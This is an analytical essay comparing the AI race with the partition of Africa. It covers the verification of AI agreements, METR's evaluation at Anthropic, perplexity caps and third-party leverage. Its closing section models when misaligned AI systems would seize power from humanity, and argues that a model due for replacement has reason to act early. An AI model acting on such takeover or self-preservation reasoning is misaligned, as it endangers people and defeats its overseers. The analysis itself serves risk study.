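Governments can sometimes do a lot in eight months, but they can also take years to act. The Berlin Conference took 103 days from its first meeting to its final signature, and the White House accord of September 2026 allows about four months to agree on minimum standards for companies' internal controls. But British officials accepted in principle in May 1883 that they needed political rights on the Niger coast, and Britain did not declare a protectorate there until June 1885. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from its proposal in 2021 to its entry into force.

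A race twenty times faster would be no harder to control than a slow one if conferences, inspections and safety research also became twenty times faster. The difficulty therefore depends on how fast AI develops compared with how fast people can respond. AI may speed up some responses, such as searching for flaws in a model or drafting a treaty. But it can't do much to speed up an election, and governments need time to see whether a rival keeps its promises.

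At one record every six weeks, the leading model would change about twice during a conference as long as the one in Berlin, and almost thirty times while a law as slow as the AI Act took shape. Governments in the 1880s could name a river in a treaty and expect it to exist when they signed, although the Rio del Rey was an exception. An agreement that set a fixed ceiling on AI ability could be out of date before it took effect. Negotiators would do better to agree on a rule for moving the ceiling, as Altman and Brockman suggest, though their proposal doesn't specify the rule.

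Governments can also do the slow part of negotiation early. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after years of argument over inspections had shown what each side would accept. Governments could start similar work on AI without first settling whether Cotra's extrapolation or Erdil's forecast is more accurate.

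## What rivals can see and check

The 1963 test-ban treaty covered explosions in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground explosions because the negotiators could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. An agreement to slow AI would also need some way to check compliance, since a developer or government that cannot tell what its rivals are doing has little reason to hold back. The colonial powers had a similar problem, because a claim in Africa was worth little unless other governments believed it.

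### How a power proved a claim

The usual proof of a claim to territory was a treaty in which an African ruler accepted a European government's protection. The agent who obtained it often left a flag behind, and his government might later add a fort or a customs post and colour the area on its maps. Maps were poor evidence. European maps showed a great range called the Mountains of Kong across West Africa until the late 1880s, when the French explorer Louis-Gustave Binger went there and found no such mountains.

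Articles 34 and 35 of the Berlin Act applied only to the coast. Article 34 required a power to notify the other signatories of a new claim, even a protectorate, so that they could object. Article 35 required effective occupation, which meant having enough authority to protect existing rights and, where this applied, freedom of trade and transit. Germany and France wanted Article 35 to cover protectorates too, but Britain did not want to govern all of its protectorates and had them excluded.

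A government could notify the others of a claim that the territory's ruler had not agreed to. In October 1889 Italy informed the powers under Article 34 of the Berlin Act that Ethiopia would conduct its foreign relations through Rome. The Italian text of a treaty signed that May required this, but the Amharic text only allowed Emperor Menelik to use Italy's help. Menelik learned of the Italian version in 1890, when European governments told him to write to them through Italy. He later renounced the treaty, and Italy gave up trying to impose its version after Ethiopia defeated it at Adwa in 1896.

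### Two treaties for Nikki

The contest for Borgu, a region now split between Benin and Nigeria, shows most of what could go wrong with treaties. The Royal Niger Company had a treaty with the ruler of Bussa, on the Niger, and claimed that he spoke for all of Borgu. French officials replied that he had no authority over Nikki, an important kingdom to the west. In 1894 the company sent Frederick Lugard to get a treaty with Nikki, while France sent Captain Henri Decoeur from the coast.

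Lugard reached Nikki on 5 November and had his treaty five days later. Decoeur arrived on 26 November and obtained one too. The king had refused to meet Lugard, so others had signed on the king's behalf. French officials later argued that this made the British treaty worthless, and that the treaty got the king's name wrong. No one in London or Paris could easily check these claims, because messengers had to carry news from Nikki on foot for weeks to reach a telegraph.

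It is also doubtful that anyone at Nikki meant to give the country away in either of the two treaties made there within a month. Lugard knew that such treaties proved little. In East Africa a few years earlier, he had written in his diary that no man who understood the company treaty he was carrying would sign it.

Neither government accepted the other's treaty, so both sent soldiers. French troops occupied Bussa in February 1897 and Nikki later that year. Joseph Chamberlain, the British Colonial Secretary, raised a new force under Lugard, which set up posts among the French ones. For some months, a clash between sentries could have started a war. In June 1898 the two governments agreed that France would keep Nikki and Britain would get Bussa, so Lugard's sixteen-day lead did not win Nikki for Britain.

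A demand for visible proof can hasten occupation. In the worked example, the first power to hold a treaty can wait until year 22 if every rival respects it, but has to send soldiers in year 8.1 if rivals respect only soldiers on the spot. The stricter standard prevents empty claims, but it brings the conquest forward by almost fourteen years. In Borgu the rivals applied a stricter standard than the Berlin Act, which set no rule for claims so far from the sea.

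### What outsiders can see of AI

A large data centre is at least as easy to find as a colonial fort. Satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment, and in many countries the developer has to apply publicly for permits and a grid connection. Chip purchases are partly visible too, because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced chips and report their sales to investors.

Outsiders see much less of what happens inside an AI company, which can use a new model for months before releasing it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The speed-up becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

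Better training methods are harder still to observe, since they may exist only as a few lines of code and in the heads of the people who wrote them. Rivals also can't see most of the effort a company puts into safety. A developer can publish a long safety report while giving safety work very few chips, and a rival could not tell from the report.

### Counting chips and power

A government that wanted to check a limit on computing power could start by recording how many advanced chips each factory made. It would then follow the chips to their buyers and compare the totals with what the buyers declared. It could also check power use. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, which would be enough for about 630,000 chips if each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, or about 470,000 if each needed 2. If the owner had declared 200,000, inspectors would have good reason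 to visit.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin School report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could check compliance with many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. However, a good deal of equipment would still have to be developed and tested before rival governments relied on it.

Counting chips this way misses smuggled chips and those that left the factory before the records began. It also can't show what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. And as developers' methods improve, they can build more capable systems with the same number of chips, so a fixed limit on chips restricts them less each year.

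### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre could see more. They could match serial numbers against the declared list and look at how the chips are connected, since training a very large model needs fast links among thousands of chips. They could then ask for records of a training run and repeat a few randomly chosen steps on computers that both sides trust. If the results differed from the records, the developer would have to explain the difference.

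Inspectors learn only about the places they visit. Iraq passed international nuclear inspections at its declared sites during the 1980s while running a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. A developer would also worry that an inspector might steal the methods that give it a lead. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), therefore suggest several independent checks: security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and arrangements that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A state would have to defeat all of these to cheat without being caught, but many of the devices do not exist yet.

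An AI data centre can also switch tasks much faster than a uranium plant. Inspectors who find a site serving customers on Monday can't be sure it isn't training a new model on Tuesday, unless they leave some kind of monitor behind.

### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine its unreleased models, internal forecasts and research plans. In 2026 METR did this at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

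METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

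Calling 1.97 "less than two" is accurate, but it gives readers little idea how close Anthropic was to its own cutoff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The larger study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the evaluators worked. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but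 Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of ability. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
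| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The third figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw signs that it soon might.

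METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, an inspector who counted only the chips used for training would have missed it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers more hope for counting chips. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and he uses a model in which

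progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, and doubling both labour and compute speeds it up by 100 per cent. Once he allows for the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If so, limits on compute for experiments would slow research a good deal, but someone would have to check how companies divide their chips between experiments and other work.

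### What Anthropic kept back

Readers cannot check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about forecasts and what might slow the research down. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the material was confidential and might help its competitors move faster.

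That is a legitimate reason, and in a race it may even be a safety reason, but the company under examination decided what to remove. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

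Giving a parliamentary committee a confidential copy would address most of Anthropic's stated objection, because the committee does not build AI models. Governments handle secrets from nuclear inspections in a similar way. Committee members would still have to trust METR on technical points, but they could at least see whether its conclusions went further than its evidence.

METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been harmless, such as lack of time or confusing accounts. Even so, outsiders still lack the most useful figure for judging whether competition is taking resources from safety work.

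Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the companies they evaluate. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member was offered a job by Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Companies can also refuse government testers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

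Even so, the study produced information that no satellite could. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected them. It found more acceleration than Anthropic's public report had suggested, and Anthropic broadly agreed. An evaluator that the company could not refuse and that could show the evidence privately to a government would be considerably better.

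### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Developers could avoid some of these problems by publishing the same simple number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity. An AI model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

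loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that assigns a probability of 1/8 to every correct token has a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.08. A model that predicted every correct token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki thinks modern AI comes mainly from training ever better predictors on very large amounts of text, so he sees this score as the best guide to overall progress. He would use it with other measurements to set the kind of limits that Altman and Brockman proposed a week later.

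Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has remained useful while many tests of ability have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which counting chips does not. For that reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

Kaplan offered to work on shared measures when he published Anthropic's figures, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. Models learn much of their skill at solving science problems and writing code at this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their scores on a general index of ability as 127 and 149, with much of the difference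 due to reinforcement learning.

A cap on loss would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which makes alignment difficult in other ways. They could also find better training methods while they waited, then advance quickly when the limit rose. A developer might stop the first stage of training just short of the limit and train the model on similar text later, under a different label.

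Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave similarly, the cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less than that, because developers would probably put more effort into the other stages. The cap would therefore be a poor way to hold ability still but a decent way to buy time, provided that developers obeyed it.

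Nobody outside can yet tell whether they do. Each company measures its own models, and two perplexity scores are comparable only if both models predict the same text. A fair comparison would need an independent body with a secret collection of text and access to every large model, released or not. Perplexity would give that body something definite to check.

### Does openness calm a race?

Rivals may keep building weapons even when they can see each other's forces. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. This made a surprise attack seem less likely, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

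In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's position can lead teams to take more risks. Roussel and colleagues find a related effect of certainty about the technology. When states are sure that superintelligence is possible, a confident leader may race, and a country that is behind may grow desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing sensible under a wider range of conditions, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed.

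The worked example can show both effects of being able to look. Suppose that a power does not know whether it has a rival, and that a rival, if there is one, is equally unsure. The winner takes everything. A power that waits until year 22 gains 16.7 if it is alone and nothing otherwise, because a rival would have moved first. If the chance of a rival is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × 16.7 on average. Claiming earlier is no better than waiting unless it brings in at least that much, so the earliest date at which anyone moves satisfies

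100*x* − 150*x*² = (1 − *q*) × 16.7.

Each power then picks a date between that one and year 22, partly at random so that a rival cannot plan to go just before it.

| Chance that a rival exists | Earliest claim if nobody can check | Expected gain, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 22 | 16.7 |
| 10% | Year 16.5 | 15 |
| 50% | Year 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 90% | Year 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Certain | Year 8.1 | 0 |

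If a power thinks there is even a one-in-ten chance that it has a rival, the earliest claim comes more than five years sooner. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent and both sides can find out the truth. A power that learns it is alone will wait until year 22 and gain 16.7, while two real rivals will claim in year 8.1 and gain nothing. Being able to check stops a lone power from racing against a rival that doesn't exist, but it makes the race between real rivals worse. The average gain is 8.3, the same as when nobody could check.

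This fits the two main AI rivalries quite well. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is hardly racing towards superintelligence, proof could do a lot to calm Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI already know they are nearly level, and more detail about which is a few weeks ahead could make both hurry.

The example leaves out agreements, though, which are the best reason to want verification. Two powers that have promised to wait until year 22 each need to know that the other isn't preparing to move early, so they need to see each other's conduct more than each other's position. In AI, conduct means whether a company has finished its safety tests, how much compute it gives to safety, and whether it is training a model it promised to delay. An evaluator could report all of this without revealing how good the company's best model is.

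A cap on ability is an exception, because checking it requires knowing roughly where each developer stands. Even then, an evaluator could limit its report to whether a developer is above or below the cap. The disclosures of November 2026 mostly gave competitors information about position rather than conduct. They included OpenAI's perplexity figures and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, but Anthropic dropped the check on its safety compute, which would have shown its conduct.

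## Third parties: those who are harmed and those who can intervene

The third parties to the AI race are those who feel its effects or could change its course without taking part. They include METR's evaluators and the British committee that asked to see their full report. Both can influence the developers of frontier models. The third parties to the partition of Africa were mainly Africans. European governments invited no African government to the Berlin Conference, and they later divided much of the continent by treaty without consulting the people who lived there.

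African rulers still had some choices, and many refused outright. In 1891, when Britain offered protection to Prempeh I of Asante, in what is now Ghana, he replied that Asante "must remain as of old" and stay friendly with all white men. Boahen quotes several such answers in *General History of Africa, Volume 7, Africa under Colonial Domination 1880-1935* and notes that all the rulers who gave them, except Menelik II of Ethiopia, lost their independence.

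### How Menelik armed Ethiopia

Menelik fell out with Italy over the treaty of 1889, whose Italian text made Ethiopia a protectorate. When he discovered this in 1890, he was in no position to fight. A cattle plague had killed most of the oxen that pulled Ethiopian ploughs, and famine and cholera had followed. Marcus's *A History of Ethiopia* describes people living on roots and grubs. So Menelik argued with Italian envoys, wrote to other governments and bought guns.

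Menelik paid for his guns with gold, ivory, coffee, hides and slaves from the south, where his armies were conquering one people after another. He bought from Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy, according to the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*. Many of the guns came through Obok, a small French colony on the coast, whose governor exceeded his orders by supplying weapons from the colony's own armouries. Italy gave Menelik thousands of rifles and millions of bullets, hoping to soften his position on the treaty. By February 1893, when he renounced it, he had 82,000 rifles and 28 cannon.

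The colonial powers had agreed in Brussels in 1890 not to sell arms to Africans. Arms still reached Ethiopia because French gunrunners wanted the profit and the French government did not want Italy to win. France hoped to reach the Nile from the east. In May 1894 Britain recognised Harar, an Ethiopian town on the way there, as part of Italy's sphere, and French officials concluded that Britain was trying to block them. An independent Ethiopia now suited France much better than an Italian one. Russia rejected Italy's claim the same year and, according to Milkias and Metaferia's *The Battle of Adwa*, sent Menelik more rifles.

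Italian troops occupied much of the northern province of Tigray in 1895, and Menelik marched north with about 100,000 men. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, his army destroyed an Italian force of some 14,500 to 17,000. About 4,000 Italians, about 2,000 of their Eritrean soldiers and between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians died. In October Italy recognised Ethiopia's full independence, though it kept Eritrea.

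Menelik was also lucky. His army was so short of food that he had ordered it to break camp on 2 March. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, had planned to wait in the hills until the Ethiopians went home. But his prime minister, Francesco Crispi, kept sending him insulting telegrams urging him to attack, and Baratieri heard a false report that much of Menelik's army was ill or away looking for food. A review of *The Battle of Adwa* in the London Review of Books attributes a good share of the victory to Italian mistakes and questions whether the battle alone kept Ethiopia independent.

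### Msiri's bargaining

Msiri tried something similar in Katanga by putting off the agents of both Rhodes and Leopold. He asked Stairs for gunpowder and stalled, but Stairs's second-in-command shot Msiri three days after the talks began.

Msiri's soldiers had muskets, but his kingdom depended on imported gunpowder. Leopold's first expedition was bringing him some, but it blew up on the way. Then the Sanga, one of the peoples he ruled, rebelled and blocked other deliveries. AfricaMuseum's *The Yeke and the Congo Free State, from confrontation to collaboration* explains that Msiri's own people, the Yeke, had come from what is now Tanzania, so they were conquerors in Katanga themselves. *Guerrilla Warfare in Katanga*, by Macola and Hogan, calls Yeke rule exploitative. When Stairs reached the capital, Msiri's main army was away putting down a revolt.

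The Yeke eventually struck a bargain with the Free State. Stairs backed Msiri's adopted son as chief of a smaller territory, and the Free State gave the Yeke guns and used them as auxiliary troops.

### Why Menelik succeeded and Msiri failed

The most important difference was what the rival power wanted. France could frustrate Italy by keeping Ethiopia independent, so it had a reason to let Menelik arm. Rhodes wanted Katanga for himself. If his men had arrived in time, Msiri might have got better terms, but neither side had a reason to leave him independent.

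Menelik also had about five years to prepare after he learned of the Italian claim, and he could import arms through French territory on the coast. Msiri had little more than a year between Sharpe's visit and Stairs's, and he lived far from any port.

Local support also mattered. Ras Mengesha, the ruler of Tigray, had been Menelik's rival and had dealt with the Italians, but he submitted to Menelik in 1894. Italian officials had taken good farmland in Eritrea for settlers, so local people were willing to guide Menelik's troops and report on the Italians. Msiri, by contrast, had made enemies of the local people in Katanga.

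The worked example shows how much resistance is worth. Suppose the people of the territory can double the cost of occupying it, from 150 to 300 at today's prices. Two rivals then make their first claim when

100*x* = 300*x*²,

which is in year 22 instead of year 8.1. Each doubling of the cost buys another 13.9 years. If a revolt halves the cost instead, to 75, the rivals will want to claim the territory at once. At the speed of the AI race, a doubling would buy about eight months.

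### Did rivalry help the weak?

Rivalry gave Ethiopia arms and time. It also helped Liberia, a republic founded by Black American settlers, because Britain, France and Germany each disliked the idea of either of the others controlling it. Liberia could also appeal to the United States, which warned France and Germany against annexing it. Liberia survived, but Britain and France took much of its land, and foreign officials ran its customs to collect what it owed. In 1907 the United States even supported a treaty that gave France more Liberian territory.

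In Cameroon and Katanga, however, rivalry made annexation come sooner. Bell and Akwa kept their independence for several years while no European government wanted to rule them, then lost it within days once two governments did. Most of Africa was more like Cameroon than Ethiopia, because a power could usually shut out its rival only by taking the land.

A ruler who gained time from rivalry between European powers could lose that protection when the powers reached an agreement. Gungunyane, who ruled the Gaza kingdom in southern Mozambique, negotiated with both Britain and Portugal for almost a decade. In 1891 the two governments agreed on a border that left most of his kingdom to Portugal, and Portuguese troops captured him in 1895. Morocco kept its independence partly because the powers could not agree on who should control it. In 1904 Britain agreed not to obstruct France in Morocco, and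 in return France agreed not to obstruct Britain in Egypt. Morocco became a French protectorate in 1912.

Boahen contends that European solidarity generally prevented African rulers from playing one power off against another. Rivalries among Africans weakened their position further. More than 90% of the soldiers in the Portuguese armies that conquered the Zambezi valley in 1902 were African, and some came from peoples who wanted to be rid of their African overlords. Menelik himself took part in the partition, claiming most of Kenya and much of northern Sudan. He said of distant powers planning to partition his region, "I do not intend to be an indifferent spectator". He conquered other peoples with weapons that European rivalry had helped him obtain.

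### The third parties to the AI race

The colonial powers needed African porters and soldiers, but they could usually hire or force enough of them. AI developers depend on other people for money, chips, electricity, staff and permission to operate, which gives third parties to the AI race leverage that most African governments lacked.

| Third party | What it can do | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
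| Voters in the racing countries | Replace the government | Elections are years apart |
| Developers' own staff | Leave, taking scarce skills with them | Many own shares, and rivals will hire them |
| Other workers | Strike, or bargain over how employers use AI | They lose this power if AI can do their jobs |
| Investors | Withhold money | They hope to profit from the race |
| Chip makers | Refuse to supply | They earn more when the race speeds up |
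| Courts and regulators | Fine a company or ban a product | They are slow, and their power stops at the border |
| States without frontier developers | Tax, refuse sites, close their markets | They may need the technology more than its sellers need them |

Of the groups that could intervene, AI developers' own staff have probably shown their power most clearly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But the employees used their leverage to bring him back, not to slow the company down. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days that year and won a contract that bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The contract protects their work but does not affect how fast developers build new models.

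Courts can make developers pay for past conduct. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This was a very large sum for a copyright case, but only about two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending at its late 2026 rate. Regulators can act faster when they already have the powers they need. In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until the company changed its privacy notices and age checks.

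Local governments can refuse water, land or power. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer redesigned it so that it wouldn't need that water and continued the project outside the city limits, much as a colonial power might have bypassed an unfriendly ruler.

The companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines are, in theory, the third parties best placed to intervene. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. If either cut off all its customers, new frontier data centres would soon run short of chips, but both have good commercial reasons not to do this. The Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, largely under American pressure. So far, then,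 this leverage has helped one racer against another.

### States without frontier developers

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, which have some international influence but are not superpowers. The forecasters who expect a losing superpower to strike first also think middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot, by themselves, force a superpower to stop. A middle power could ally itself with a superpower, but this would work only if the ally won the race, kept control of its AI and avoided a devastating war. If each had a 70 per cent chance, independently of the others, all three would happen only about a third of the time. Even then, the ally could treat the middle power as it liked, as Liberia found on a smaller scale in 1907.

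Even if AI progress levels off, the forecasters see a risk that foreign companies will come to run large parts of middle powers' economies, leaving those countries with less influence. Their pessimism is most justified for countries acting alone. Together, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control several steps in advanced chipmaking that neither superpower could quickly replace. To slow the race, they would have to restrict both superpowers at once, which would take a lot of courage, especially from Taiwan.

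Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, warn that companies in rich countries may automate the telephone and computing work they now send abroad, and that cheap labour may stop attracting factories. They also fear deadlier wars and longer-lasting dictatorships. They urge everyone who cares about these countries to use whatever influence they have while developers are still building the systems. A government whose main bargaining strength is cheap labour would do better to bargain before AI makes that labour less valuable.

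African governments can at least choose among suppliers. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, Okolo (2026) reports that the Chinese company Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and mobile-network laboratories. She also cites estimates that China pays for about ten times more new electricity generation on the continent than the United States does, and that it does so in fifteen countries, compared with three for the United States. Western governments have put more into research, training and help with drafting rules, although the United States cut back when it dismantled its aid agency. The United Arab Emirates has offered $1 billion for AI projects across the continent. Okolo advises governments to spread their contracts among suppliers from several regions and to insist that the systems work together.

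This is roughly what Menelik did, and competition between suppliers should bring better terms. But Menelik could still use his Italian rifles when he fought Italy, whereas a provider can cut off a cloud service. A country that relies on a cloud service is more like Msiri, whose muskets were useless without imported powder. Open-weight models are more like rifles because a government can keep its own copy, though it still needs chips to run them, which are scarce in Africa.

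Some African states can also withhold minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, much of it in the region that Leopold and Rhodes raced for. In February 2025 it suspended cobalt exports, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. Prices rose sharply. The ban would not have slowed an AI developer much, because cobalt matters more for batteries than for AI chips. Still, Msiri had no comparable way to pressure buyers overseas.

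### Racers who live among the people they endanger

The strongest objection to comparing third parties in the Scramble with those in an AI race is that AI developers live among the people they put at risk. They are subject to the same laws and would probably die in the same catastrophe. People who fear AI can therefore warn any developer that the developer is also in danger, and many developers agree, whereas Menelik could not credibly warn Crispi that invading Ethiopia might destroy Rome.

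The difference is real, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. About four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They cannot vote in American elections, and their courts have little power over a company whose staff and computers are elsewhere. A call-centre worker in Nairobi has almost as little influence over the people who make the important decisions about AI as the Duala had over Bismarck.

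Africans occasionally found allies among voters in a country that was racing for territory. In 1895 three rulers from what is now Botswana, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, toured Britain to stop the government from handing their lands to Rhodes's company. They spoke in churches and town halls, and the government kept most of their land under the Crown. The three rulers remained under British rule, but on much better terms than Rhodes would have given them. People outside the United States and China could campaign in the same way.

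Developers would also suffer only some of the harm. A loss of control could kill everyone, but lost jobs in Manila or a better-equipped secret police would hardly affect an engineer in San Francisco. Tan's argument suggests that even a danger everyone shares may not slow a racer who expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

Shared danger matters more to the public than to the companies, because the public bears the risk but gets only part of the benefits. Law can turn the public's caution into restraint because it binds all the companies in a country, so none has to hold back alone. African rulers had no legislature that could bind both Leopold and Rhodes.

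### Governments that join the race

This advantage disappears if the government decides to race too. Britain turned down requests from its own merchants and consuls in West Africa for years before it started annexing territory. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, a struggling chip maker. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws on AI, partly on the grounds that differing rules would hold back American companies. The White House accord suggests that the administration also wants some safeguards, but a government that fears losing to China has a reason to keep them light.

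Voters do not always push for restraint. British and French newspapers called for firmness over Fashoda. Italians supported Crispi's war while it went well, even though Ethiopians were dying in it, and turned on him only after thousands of Italian soldiers died at Adwa. He fell from power within days, and Milkias and Metaferia report that some in the crowds shouted "Long live Menelik!"

Still, voters can restrain a government that is racing. In the 1950s American and Soviet nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and researchers found traces of it in American children's baby teeth. Public alarm helped bring about the test-ban treaty of 1963, in the middle of the arms race. But both governments moved their tests underground and went on building bombs. The treaty dealt with the harm that parents could see but did little to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Voters may likewise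 get limits on AI that takes their jobs or breaks into their bank accounts well before they get limits on training systems that nobody can control.

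## When the rivals are AI systems

So far, the colonial powers have stood for AI developers and their governments. Here they stand for several misaligned AI systems, and all of humanity is in the position of the African societies. Each system might one day be able to take power from people, and its chances might improve if it waited. But a rival system, or its own replacement, could take power first, which would give it a reason to act early.

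### What the argument assumes

Nobody has built AI systems of this kind. They would need goals that extend years beyond their current task, and those goals would have to conflict, so that one system's success left little for the others. Each system would also need a real chance of overpowering the people who own the computers it runs on.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who have modelled such a contest, build much of this into their definitions. They consider only AI systems that understand their strategic situation, make plans and seek power, and they assume such systems would improve themselves whenever they could. Their results therefore cannot show that anyone will build such a system.

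There are good reasons for doubt. A system trained on many different tasks may have no single aim that overrides the rest. A system with a modest aim could achieve it without fighting anyone. Taking control is also hard for a system that needs people to run power stations and replace broken chips. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier disagreed about how likely AI is to seek power.

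### Waiting while competitors multiply

A simple model from an online discussion of AI risk shows why such a system might hurry. Let *P(t)* be the chance that a system defeats humanity if it acts in year *t*. Let *N(t)* be the number of systems competing for control by then, including this one. If each is equally likely to come out on top in the end, the system's chance of final success is

*S(t) = P(t)/N(t)*.

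Waiting raises *P* because the system gains knowledge and resources, but waiting also raises *N*. Suppose the system starts alone with a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity. The table compares two pairs of invented growth rates.

| Year | Final success if *P* doubles yearly and *N* grows 1.5-fold | Final success if *P* grows 1.5-fold yearly and *N* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
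| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

In the middle column, the system's best option is to wait about 6.6 years. By then it is certain to defeat humanity, so waiting longer would only add competitors. There are already almost fifteen, so its overall chance of success is 6.8 per cent.

In the right-hand column, waiting never helps, so the system acts at once on a 1 per cent chance. It would do the same if it started with a 10 or 0.1 per cent chance, because only the growth rates matter. The systems that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to gamble immediately.

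Competition also favours quick plans over reliable ones. At the middle column's growth rates, a plan with a 50 per cent chance of defeating humanity after two years would face only 2.25 competitors on average. Its final chance would be 22 per cent, more than three times that of the slow plan that always defeats humanity.

A developer can create the same pressure without an outside competitor by replacing its own model. If the new version has different goals, the old one has as much to lose as it would to a competitor's system. A system due for replacement after one year would have a final chance of only 1.3 per cent by then, but it would not last until year 6.6.

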